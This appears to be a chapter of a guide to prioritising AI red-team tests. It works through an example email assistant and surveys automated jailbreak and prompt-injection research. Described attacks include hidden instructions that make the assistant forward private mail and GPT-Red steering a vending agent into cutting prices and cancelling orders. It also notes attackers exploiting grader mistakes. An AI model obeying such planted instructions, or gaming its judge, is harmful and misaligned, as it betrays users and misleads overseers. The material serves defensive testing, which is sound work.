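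Anthropic's scale came out of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. The US Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests found several less capable models could do the same things. There was no agreed way to judge how much this finding mattered.

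Anthropic has since put the model back into service and published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
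- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

The sum of the four sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding on such a scale is close to multiplying, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Capability gain is the one axis where a zero makes the whole result zero, as it would in multiplication. The draft rates a jailbreak with no capability gain CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy it is to find and use.

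Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same model behaviour would score zero. Teams should therefore date their scores and redo them when better tools come out.

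The draft scale doesn't suit the email assistant. A hidden instruction that makes it forward private mail gives the attacker no new hacking skill, so a strict reading would rate the attack CJS-0. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter also argues that AI companies shouldn't own the scale on which others judge their models, and that a body such as OWASP would be a better owner. Its author has a stake in this as a founding member of AIVSS, but the objection is still reasonable.

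Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, already use scores routinely. 0DIN sorts hundreds of submissions a month on a scale from 0 to 10 for jailbreak tactics, which it describes in *Jailbreak Evaluation*.

A severity score can help a team choose between families of attacks, but variants within a family will often get the same score. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that rated threats to systems built on language models, scored several forms of jailbreak separately and gave most of them the same impact and likelihood. The score also depends on the method. The review used both CVSS and an older OWASP method, and the OWASP ratings were usually higher, with six threats rated critical, compared with none under CVSS.

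### How scores mislead, and some repairs

Many teams rate likelihood and damage from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. The trouble is that ratings give an order without saying how far apart the levels are. AIVSS includes a caveat about this distinction, between ordinal and interval scales. The email team's own figures show the effect if it numbers the different values of each factor from lowest to highest:

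| Candidate | Product of ranks | Risk in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | 900 |
| D | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 600 |
| B | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 200 |
| C | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 10 |

A and D now tie, and B scores only a third higher than C instead of twenty times as high. The ranks don't show the most important fact about C, that its chance of use is 25 times smaller than the next lowest. Rough probabilities and dollar amounts are better than ranks, even when the team is uncomfortable writing down such estimates.

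But dollar figures can look more exact than they are. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, note that subjective interpretation often influences even CVSS scores, which analysts assign under detailed published rules. The email team has no such rules for guessing how many thieves will try candidate B. It should give each factor a range, as in these invented examples:

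| Candidate | Weakness exists | Someone uses it | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8–0.95 | 0.3–0.8 | 1,000–4,000 | 240–3,040 |
| D | 0.05–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 | 2,000–8,000 | 20–3,840 |
| B | 0.1–0.5 | 0.05–0.5 | 2,000–8,000 | 10–2,000 |
| C | 0.2–0.8 | 0.001–0.05 | 1,000–4,000 | 0.2–160 |

The only firm conclusion is that A is a bigger risk than C. The ranges for A, B and D overlap so much that their order is a matter of judgement. Multiplying all the low ends together, and all the high ends, exaggerates the spread, because the team is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on every factor. A computer can instead draw each factor at random from its range a few thousand times and count how often each candidate comes first.

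How a team groups attack variants can change their ranking even if the estimated risk stays the same. If the team splits candidate A into ten wordings and divides its 900 equally among them, each gets 90 and falls below B. If it gives every wording the full 900, it counts the same loss ten times. Counting practices can also affect data on real software flaws. Garrity links much of the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to security companies assigning CVE numbers to many more flaws in WordPress plugins.

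One solution is to group attacks by the fix that would stop them. A confirmation step before each outgoing message would obstruct A, B and C, which total 1,110, compared with 600 for D. The total is a little too high if two thieves might rob the same mailbox, but splitting A into more wordings no longer changes the total.

The team should also check how much each estimate would have to change to alter the ranking. Guru and colleagues did a similar check on ARiES by removing technical skill from the score. The top six attackers stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a rank correlation of 0.96.

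For the email assistant, C would match A only if C's chance of use rose from 0.01 to 0.9, so it isn't worth debating whether the true figure is 0.02. D would overtake A if the chance that its weakness exists rose from the current guess of 0.3 to above 0.45, so the early check for an exposed credential could change the order.

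## When a test result is worth its cost

A test is worth paying for only if at least one of its possible results would change what the team does. Candidate A, the copied hidden instruction, ranked first when the email team multiplied the chance of a weakness, the chance that someone uses it and the damage. But A isn't necessarily the best candidate to test, because the team is already 90% sure that its weakness exists and will probably pay to fix it whatever a test finds.

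Decision theorists call this benefit the **value of information**. It is how much the team can expect a result to improve a decision, before subtracting the cost of the test. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) explains it with the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. The most the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid is its expected profit with that knowledge minus its expected profit without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) had already covered the subject, including the choice between two actions. A red team's results usually inform a choice of that kind, because the developer either fixes a weakness or leaves it alone.

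In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier applies the same logic to ordinary security testing. He sees no point in uncovering flaws that nobody is going to fix. He accepts one other reason to test: to get a frightening report that persuades the boss to spend more. That also fits the theory, since the report changes the boss's decision.

### What a perfect test is worth

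Suppose a test always reveals whether the weakness exists. Let p be the chance that the weakness exists, L the expected loss if it exists and stays unfixed, and F the cost of fixing it. L includes the chance that someone uses the weakness. For candidate B, the tailored hidden instruction, that chance is 0.25 and the loss if someone uses it is 4,000, so L = 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000 (the figures are invented, and losses are in thousands of dollars).

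Without a test, the team can pay F for the fix or accept an average loss of pL. It should choose the cheaper option, which costs min(pL, F).

With the test, the team spends nothing on a fix if the weakness doesn't exist. If it does exist, which has probability p, the team pays the smaller of L and F. The average cost is then p·min(L, F), and the value of the test is the difference:

$$V = \min(pL, F) - p\min(L, F)$$

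For the four candidates, assuming that each has its own fix and that the fix works:

| Candidate | p | L | F | Value of a perfect test | Cost of the test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: tailored hidden instruction | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| D: stolen credential | 0.3 | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| A: copied hidden instruction | 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| C: optimised string | 0.5 | 20 | 200 | 0 | 80 | −80 |

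The order by risk was A, D, B, C. By net value it is B, D, A, C.

A drops to third because the team should fix it even without a test. Leaving it alone would cost 900 on average and the fix costs 200, so a test can help only in the 10% of cases where there is nothing to fix. It saves 200 in those cases, or 20 on average. The test costs only 5, so it is still worth running, but the team shouldn't delay the fix to wait for the result.

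C is last for the opposite reason. Even if the team knew the weakness existed, it would accept a loss of 20 rather than pay 200 for the fix. No test result could change that decision, so the test is worth nothing, even though the team has no idea whether the weakness exists.

B comes first because the team doesn't know what to do about it. The average loss from leaving it alone is 200, exactly the cost of the fix. When L is greater than F, the formula simplifies to

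$$V = \begin{cases} p(L-F) & \text{if } p < F/L \\ (1-p)F & \text{if } p \geq F/L \end{cases}$$

The top line is the loss avoided by fixing something the team would have ignored, and the bottom line is the money saved by not fixing something that works. The value is highest where the two lines meet, at p = F/L, which for B is 0.2. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) describes similar results for other choices between two actions, in which information is worth most to someone indifferent between the actions.

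A limited budget can change which tests to run. With a budget of 80, the team should test B and D, for a total net value of 150. With a budget of 50, B alone exceeds the budget, and the team's best choice is A and D, for a total of 65.

### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests miss weaknesses and raise false alarms. Let s be the **hit rate**, the chance that the test succeeds if the weakness exists, and f the **false-alarm rate**, the chance that it appears to succeed if the weakness doesn't exist. A false alarm might come from a judge misreading a response, or from a fake mailbox with weaker protection than the real product. The chance of an apparent success is

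$$P_+ = ps + (1-p)f$$

and the chance of a clean result is P₋ = 1 − P₊. After either result, the team again chooses the cheaper of fixing and leaving alone, so the value becomes

$$V = \min(pL, F) - \min(psL,\, P_+F) - \min(p(1-s)L,\, P_-F)$$

Suppose B's test has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attack appears to succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. The team would then fix the weakness, which adds 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the average cost. A clean result has probability 0.8 and lowers the chance of a weakness from 20% to 5%. The team would then make no fix, and missed weaknesses add 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40. The average cost falls from 200 to 80, so the test is worth 120, or 60 after subtracting its own cost.

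With the same error rates, D's test would have no value, because the team should pay for the fix whatever the result. The fix costs 100 and the loss would be 2,000, so the team should fix the weakness if the chance that a thief can steal the credential is above 5%. After a clean result, that chance would still be 8%. D's test would have to catch the weakness about 88% of the time to have any value, and about 92% of the time to cover its cost of 20. For A, the test would have to catch the weakness about 98% of the time to be worth even 5.

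An imperfect test can cost more than it is worth, even when a perfect test at the same price would be worth buying. Bickel gives the example of an oil company considering a $2 million seismic survey before it drills a well. Knowing the well's value exactly would be worth $3.96 million. But the survey's results have a correlation of only 0.5 with the well's value, so for a risk-neutral company, Bickel's formula puts the survey's worth at about $0.83 million.

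A red team rarely knows its own hit rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring it on a "positive control", a model known to have the problem. The email team could weaken a copy of the assistant and count how often its testers notice. It would also need to run the test on a version it believes to be sound, because an attack that appears to succeed against every version can't distinguish unsafe ones from sound ones. In Kaur's illustration, suppose one campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while five others each succeed against 90% and 85%. The first campaign's failure is stronger evidence of safety than the failure of all five others.

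Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one after seeing the last response, has run one trial. This matters for B because rehearsing and adjusting make it a tailored attack. To get a second trial, the team would need a different tester to start from nothing.

Scoring methods can produce many false alarms. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured a 96.0% success rate for attacks in languages with little training text when they scored responses by matching keywords, but only 2.7% when a language model judged the responses under stricter instructions. If the false-alarm rate of B's test rose from 5% to 50%, the test would be worth only 48, less than its cost. The email team can mostly avoid this problem by checking whether the assistant sent the message.

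Weaknesses are easier to miss because a model's responses vary from one attempt to the next. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a judge scored ten responses to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum, so repeating an attempt can raise a test's hit rate considerably.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. A clean result, like a lack of reported attacks, is more reassuring when a problem would probably have been detected.

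### When one result informs others

So far we have assumed a single weakness that one test of B can find. In practice, the team could write many tailored instructions, and the result of testing one changes the value of testing the next.

Suppose the first test of B finds nothing, and the chance of a weakness falls to 5%. A second variant with the same error rates would be worth 22.5, compared with 120 for the first. It isn't worth spending another 60 on, but it may be worth building if the team can reuse the account, the mailbox and what it has learned about the assistant. If the first test appears to succeed, the chance of a weakness rises to 80% and a second variant is worth nothing, because the team should fix the weakness whatever the second result is.

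The 22.5 assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A paraphrase of the first instruction would probably fail for the same reason as the original, in which case testing it would be worth almost nothing. Kaur discounts such near-duplicates by how closely their results agree. If each template supplies 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent prompts.

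It would be just as wrong to judge a whole family of attacks by one variant. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried multiple variants of two known attacks on 100 harmful requests. Mistral-7B complied with 69 requests under the best variant of one attack and 88 under at least one variant, so the best variant worked on about 78% of the requests on which the family worked. For the other attack, tested against Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 36 variants succeeded on 17 requests and all of them together on 43. The best variant therefore covered only 40% of the family's successes, and an average variant covered about 6%.

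Dividing the two figures gives the team a rough hit rate for a single variant. If an average version of that second attack failed, the estimate for the family would barely change. The team would do better to choose a few dissimilar versions, since Maple and colleagues found that different versions succeeded on different requests.

Results from one model can also help predict results for another. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses stored responses from previously tested models to predict how susceptible untested ones are, for a fraction of the testing budget. After an update to the assistant, last year's results could give the team a better starting estimate of p than a guess.

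Fixes can also overlap, which can overturn the ranking. Suppose the confirmation step for outgoing messages costs 200 and stops A, B and C completely. Their combined expected loss is 1,110, so the team should build the step. If a perfect test showed that A's weakness didn't exist, the expected loss from B and C would still be 210, and the team would still build it. A perfect test of B wouldn't change the decision either, because the expected loss from A and C is 910.

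Each test is therefore worth nothing by itself, but the two together are worth about 15. There is an 8% chance (0.1 × 0.8) that neither weakness exists, in which case the team could save 190 by accepting C's expected loss of 10 and not building the step. Since 15 is far below the tests' combined cost of 65, the team should build the step without running either test. D, which the step doesn't affect, then becomes the most valuable of the original four tests.

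Many measures of information have diminishing returns, and for those, always picking the most informative next test achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that the value of information for a decision doesn't always have diminishing returns, because it can take several results to convince someone to change course. A team that evaluates its tests one at a time could therefore reject every test in a combination that was worth running. Checking every combination is simple with four candidates, but each added candidate doubles the number of combinations.

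### Little published use in red teaming

There seems to be no public example of an AI red team choosing its attacks by this calculation. Kaur comes closest, but it helps a team decide how large a test must be, not which attack to test. In that paper, the decision is whether to deploy a model, and the evidence required depends on how much worse an unsafe deployment would be than an unnecessary delay. If it would be 100 times worse and the team starts with even odds that the model is safe, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a model that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails on 0.5% would then take 915 prompts without a failure. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% would take about 92,000.

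Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe tests for dangerous capabilities in terms of the value of information. They model how far such tests underestimate a system's abilities and how late the tests detect that it has crossed a threshold. They recommend dividing investment between tests for the most severe dangers and tests for abilities just beyond those that systems are known to have. They don't compare the cost of a test with how much it would improve a decision.

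Outside security, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a method for choosing measurements to inform a decision. An organisation wants to know whether people working with an AI agent do better than either would alone, but running every task all three ways can cost more than the answer is worth. The method picks which missing comparison to run on which task, to come as close as possible to settling the question within a fixed budget.

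*DiagEval* (2026), a tool for finding out why a software test failed, ranks its next checks by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the cause. That works when the goal is to find the cause. For the email assistant, ranking by uncertainty would put A last and C first, because a 50% chance is as uncertain as a yes-or-no question can be. The team would then spend 80 on C, the one test that can't affect any decision.

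*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) orders a library of 30 known attacks to maximise the chance of at least one success within a few attempts. Sorting them by past success rate alone produced a jailbreak within five attempts for 77% of harmful requests to GPT-5.2. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) helps a team decide whether to spend its computing budget on many attacks written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one, again to find the attack most likely to work. Both papers are useful to a team that needs a working example, but a team testing the email assistant with this aim would start with A, whose result it can already predict.

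The gap may exist partly because evaluation and risk management are still poorly connected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have little guidance on how to use evaluation results in broader models of risk. Without such a model, a team has no figure for L. Some companies may do these calculations privately.

### The probabilities are guesses

A sceptic could reasonably say that the table turns guesses into a ranking that looks scientific. As with the risk ranking, the team can check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. In the table below, the middle column has the ranges the team gave earlier for the chance that each weakness exists. The right-hand column shows when a perfect test would cover its cost, if L and F are correct:

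| Candidate | Team's range for p | Test covers its cost if p is between |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80–95% | 0.6% and 97.5% |
| B | 10–50% | 7.5% and 70% |
| C | 20–80% | Never |
| D | 5–60% | 1.1% and 80% |

The decision to test A, B and D but not C holds across the team's whole range for p, so the team doesn't need to debate whether B's chance is 15% or 30%.

B's result is less secure in other respects. With the imperfect test, the range shrinks to between about 11% and 37%, so someone who believes the chance is 50% should fix B without testing it. The result also depends on L. A perfect test of B covers its cost only if L is at least 500, which means at least a 12.5% chance that someone uses the weakness. The team guessed 25%, but its range went down to 5%, where the test would be worth nothing. Spending another day on what attackers would gain from a mailbox may be more useful than spending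 it on whether the assistant is vulnerable.

By the same method, testing C would be worth its cost only if the chance of its use were at least 18%, and the team guesses it is 1%.

### Attackers respond to fixes

In the standard theory, information can't have negative value because the recipient can ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) accordingly defines the value of a signal by how much it could reduce losses if someone used it optimally. But a company can't always ignore a test result. Schneier points out that a report of unfixed flaws may come up in a lawsuit after a breach, leaving the company worse off than if it had never had the report.

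A test's value can also depend on how opponents respond. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where competitors may change their behaviour because of an experiment. Attackers rarely see a red team's private test, but some will switch to another attack after a fix.

Attackers stopped by a fix may find another way in, so the team can define L as the loss the fix would prevent even after some of them do. If half the thieves stopped by A's fix found another way in, A's L would fall from 1,000 to 500. The fix would still be worthwhile, because 0.9 × 500 is 450, more than double its cost.

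The team should also recalculate the other rows after each fix. If blocking A doubled the chance that someone uses B's weakness, B's L would rise to 2,000. A perfect test of B would still be worth 160, but the value of the imperfect one would fall from 120 to 80, because the loss from missing the weakness would double. The team, which had been indifferent about fixing B, should then fix it unless a test finds no weakness.

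### Attacks that aren't in the table

The calculation can only compare attacks that somebody has thought of. When the email team searched ATLAS, it found a memory-poisoning attack that none of its four candidates covered, and there may be others that no catalogue lists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that red teams often look for "unknown unknowns" without trying to measure anything. A team cannot assign a probability to each of those in advance.

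The team can instead reserve part of its budget for exploration and judge exploration by its past results. Suppose a week of open-ended testing costs 20, and one week in five reveals a new weakness whose fix saves 200 more than it costs (these figures are invented). Exploration then returns an average of 40 a week, twice its cost. The planned tests have higher estimated returns, about 2.7 times the cost for B's perfect test and 3.5 times for D's. But if a fourth planned test would return less than twice its cost, the team should fund another week of exploration instead.

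A team that funded only the work with the highest estimated return would probably explore too little. Estimates for planned tests are more detailed than those for exploration, which makes them more persuasive but not necessarily more accurate. A new team also has no record of what exploration yields, and can get one only by exploring. It therefore makes sense to set aside the reserve for exploration before ranking anything else.

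There is no established size for the reserve, so any figure, such as a tenth or a fifth of the budget, would be a guess. A product with new abilities, such as an assistant that has just gained memory, probably needs a larger reserve than one that has barely changed in a year. The team should give the reserve to people who didn't write the table, because the people who wrote it have already listed the attacks they could think of.

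## Redirecting effort as results come in, and deciding when to stop

The email team estimated the value of each test before running any. As results arrive, it has to keep deciding whether to make its next attempt with a family of attacks that has already worked or one it has barely tried. Repeating what works (**exploitation**) brings more successes now, but trying a less familiar family (**exploration**) may uncover a better one. Statisticians call this choice the "multi-armed bandit" problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds.

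In an invented example, instructions hidden in the body of an email have worked in 3 of 10 attempts, and instructions hidden in calendar invitations have failed in both of 2 attempts. A team that always picked the type of attack with the best record would never try another invitation. But two failures are weak evidence, because an attack that works 30% of the time still fails twice in a row 49% of the time. A team that split its attempts evenly would make the opposite mistake and keep testing invitations long after it was clear how well they worked.

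### Thompson sampling

**Thompson sampling** avoids both mistakes by choosing each family as often as that family is likely to be the best one. It works as follows:

1. Give each family a probability distribution for its success rate. Before any tests, a common choice is the uniform distribution, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, this becomes a beta distribution, written Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).
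2. Draw one random number from each family's distribution.
3. Run an attack from the family with the highest number.
4. Add the result to that family's count and go back to step 2.

In the example, the email family has the distribution Beta(4, 8), with an average of 33%. The invitation family has Beta(1, 3), with an average of 25% but a much wider spread. The chance that a draw from Beta(1, 3) exceeds some value x is (1 − x)³. Averaging this over the email family's distribution gives the chance that the invitation family wins the draw:

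$$\frac{8 \times 9 \times 10}{12 \times 13 \times 14} \approx 0.33$$

The team would therefore test the email family 67% of the time and the invitation family 33%. If the next invitation failed, its family's share would fall to 24%, and if it succeeded, the share would rise to 59%. Even after ten straight failures, the team would try an invitation about one time in 20.

The team should define success according to the purpose of the test. For instance, a team looking for faults should count only attacks that reveal a new one, or the sampling will keep favoring attacks on the same weakness.

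A team estimating risk has to be careful with the overall success rate, because Thompson sampling inflates it by directing more attempts to the attacks that seem to work best. Suppose, as an invented example, that one attack family works 30% of the time and another 5%, and the first gets 80 of 100 attempts. The average success rate will be 25%. If real attackers used the first family only a tenth of the time and the second otherwise, their success rate would be 7.5%.

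The team should also discount or discard its old counts whenever the assistant changes.

### Searching trillions of combinations

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the US bank Capital One applied Thompson sampling to a much larger set of options. They started from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than eight trillion possibilities, so they could not keep a separate count for each.

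They instead trained a small neural network to predict success from the meaning of the texts, so that one result also changes the estimates for similar combinations. In each round, the system picks 500 combinations at random, and the network estimates each one's success rate, with a margin of uncertainty. The system uses these figures to draw a random number for each combination, then chooses the combination with the highest number. One language model writes an attack from that combination, the target responds, and another model judges the response. The network learns from the verdict. Once a combination has succeeded, the system doesn't use it again.

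Zymet and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of three models, with a cautious setting that explored more and an aggressive one that exploited more. They compared both with choosing combinations at random. The table gives the success rate per attempt, followed by the number of different harmful requests that worked at least once:

| Target model | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
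| Mistral 7B | 25.2%; 2,408 | 36.3%; 3,021 | 56.7%; 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8%; 864 | 15.5%; 1,321 | 45.0%; 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3%; 1,763 | 24.7%; 2,240 | 55.8%; 1,900 |

Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive setting had five times as many successes as random choice but found only 22% more harmful requests that the model would fulfil. The cautious setting had fewer than twice as many successes as random choice but found 53% more of these requests. A team that wants to know which harmful requests a model will fulfil should therefore choose the cautious setting, despite its much lower success rate. A team more interested in tactics might choose the aggressive one, which succeeded with about twice as many tactics against this model.

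Training the network on one model also helped it attack another. After training on Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B without retraining, nearly three times the rate for random choice. A team can probably reuse much of what it has learned when the developer replaces the model.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the method got Llama 3 70B to comply with 93.4% of 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts at each. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 67.2%. A run took 10 to 12 hours, about as long as one that chose at random. However, Zymet and colleagues tested only three openly available models, all now old, and acknowledge that their main automated judge may have wrongly marked some attacks as successes and others as failures.

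AdversaryPilot's *AI Red Team Strategy* describes an open-source planner that uses Thompson sampling on a smaller scale. The planner recommends techniques, the team tries them with other tools, and the planner updates its beta distributions from the results. It combines each random draw with a score for seven factors, including how well the technique fits the target, how much the result would reveal and how many queries it would use. To show whether a ranking depends on arbitrary weights, it changes each weight by 20% and checks whether the order holds.

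AdversaryPilot's *MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner* correctly says that all 70 of its techniques map to ATLAS, but two-thirds of the techniques it lists map to the entry for prompt injection or its sub-technique for indirect injection. These include memory poisoning, which has a separate ATLAS entry. The planner's own list of techniques therefore distinguishes tests better than the ATLAS mapping does.

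### Why success alone narrows the search

Automated attackers have long tended to find one attack that works and repeat it. A reward based only on success doesn't push the search to look for a second weakness once it has found an easy one. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes both this repetition and the opposite problem, in which the attacks are new but don't work.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, a paper from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, measured what such a search gives up. They defined harm by the 14 categories in the policy for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, instead of a fixed list of requests. An attacking model wrote 20,000 prompts for each category, and the target, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each one five times. A prompt counted as successful only if all five answers were unsafe. Besides the success rate, they scored three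 things:

- *Coverage* is the share of the categories in which more than 10% of prompts succeed, after removing near-duplicates.
- *Diversity* is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts in a category.
- *Fidelity* is how closely the prompts resemble a chosen distribution, in this case real people's messages to a chatbot. A language model trained on such messages measures how predictable the real and generated prompts are, and the score compares the two.

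They then trained the attacking model on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts. They removed similar prompts from the successful examples to encourage variety. To make the attacks more realistic, they also added pairs in which both prompts worked but one read more like a real message.

| Training of the attacking model | Coverage | Success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
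| None | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| For success only | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| For success and diversity | 86% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| For success and fidelity | 86% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| For all three | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate but made the attacks less varied and less realistic. Training for diversity and fidelity as well lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, but produced 76% more topics and a better fidelity score than the untrained model had. That tradeoff would be worthwhile for most teams.

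Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage for discovering risks, diversity for producing training data and fidelity for estimating how often a live product will misbehave. Fidelity scores need careful interpretation because the real messages in their study came from ordinary chatbot users, who are mostly not attackers. A high score therefore shows that a prompt sounds normal, not that a criminal would send it. The email team would need a sample of real planted instructions for comparison, but the web searches for such instructions did not cover private email.

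Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are also judgement calls. A category in which 9% of prompts succeed counts as uncovered, although a product owner would want to know about those successes.

Hu and colleagues' method also scored highly on HarmBench without any training. With up to 30 prompts per request, it got GPT-4o to comply with 99.5% of 200 requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 96%. Both models were well out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026, and the team did not test newer commercial models that reason before answering.

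### Training an attacker against its targets

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack other models through **self-play**, in which the attacker and several defending models train against each other. The defender works on an ordinary task, such as summarising search results. The attacker gets a goal, such as stealing data, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if that attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. As the defenders learn to resist old attacks, the attacker has to find new ones.

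When Wallace and colleagues tried this with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders with different strengths led the attacker to target each one's weaknesses. In an early run against nine defenders, an attack that beat one often failed against the others. Using varied defenders seems to have helped keep the attacks varied, as Hu and colleagues did by removing similar prompts from their training data.

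GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest published training run devoted to safety.

For indirect prompt injections, the rules let the attacker alter only one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a few unprivileged files. It couldn't touch the user's instruction files or change how the defender's tools worked. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these rules and gave rejected attacks no reward. Without these checks, the attacker could have earned reward by editing things that no outsider could reach.

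After a test, GPT-Red sometimes saw everything the defender had done and the probabilities the defender had assigned to each piece of text. A thief attacking the email assistant from outside would normally see neither. GPT-Red is a fairly realistic model of where an attacker can put an instruction, but it has more information than most attackers would.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human red teamers wrote indirect prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Part of this lead comes from testing drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't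 better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The plan was much the same as for candidate B, the hidden instruction tailored to the email assistant. The result is good evidence that practising on a copy can prepare an attack on the real product, at least when the copy is faithful.

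Whether to refine a few attacks or write many at once probably depends on whether a team is shorter of computing power or of queries to the defender. Hu and colleagues found that writing many prompts at once could beat refining a few when both methods used the same amount of computing power. Wallace and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of queries to the defender, and found that refining an attack step by step beat independent tries. The different limits may explain why the two results seem to disagree. The email team would do better to refine its attacks if every attempt has to run in a slow simulated mailbox, and to write many at once if it can screen them on a stand-in model that takes little computing power.

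OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models. Earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model in July 2026, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4% per attempt. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked.

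OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and types of task it had kept out of training, and the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts, depending on the test. These tests were deliberately hard and left out the product's other defences, but they are a better guide than the 0.05% figure to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks or tasks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the competition, but nobody had revised those attacks for the new model.

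### What is scarce when attacks are cheap

A team with a tool like GPT-Red now has more attacks to try than places to try them or people to deal with the results.

Wallace and colleagues made their test environments by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. They interrupted a tool call, let the attacker edit the response and then let the defender continue. Few other companies have such a collection of tasks. The email team has one fake mailbox, and until it builds a calendar and an address book too, it can't test whether a calendar invitation would work better than an email, however good its attacking model is.

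Judging gets harder as attackers improve, because a search rewarded by a judge will also find the judge's mistakes. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a defender had instructions never to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading code would count the Chinese characters as a violation. They describe such borderline cases as a common trick of their attacking models. Thompson sampling would make the problem worse by directing more attempts to attack families that only appear to succeed. To use invented figures, if a judge wrongly reported success for 20% of one family's harmless results, that family would look twice as good as one that really worked 10% of the time.

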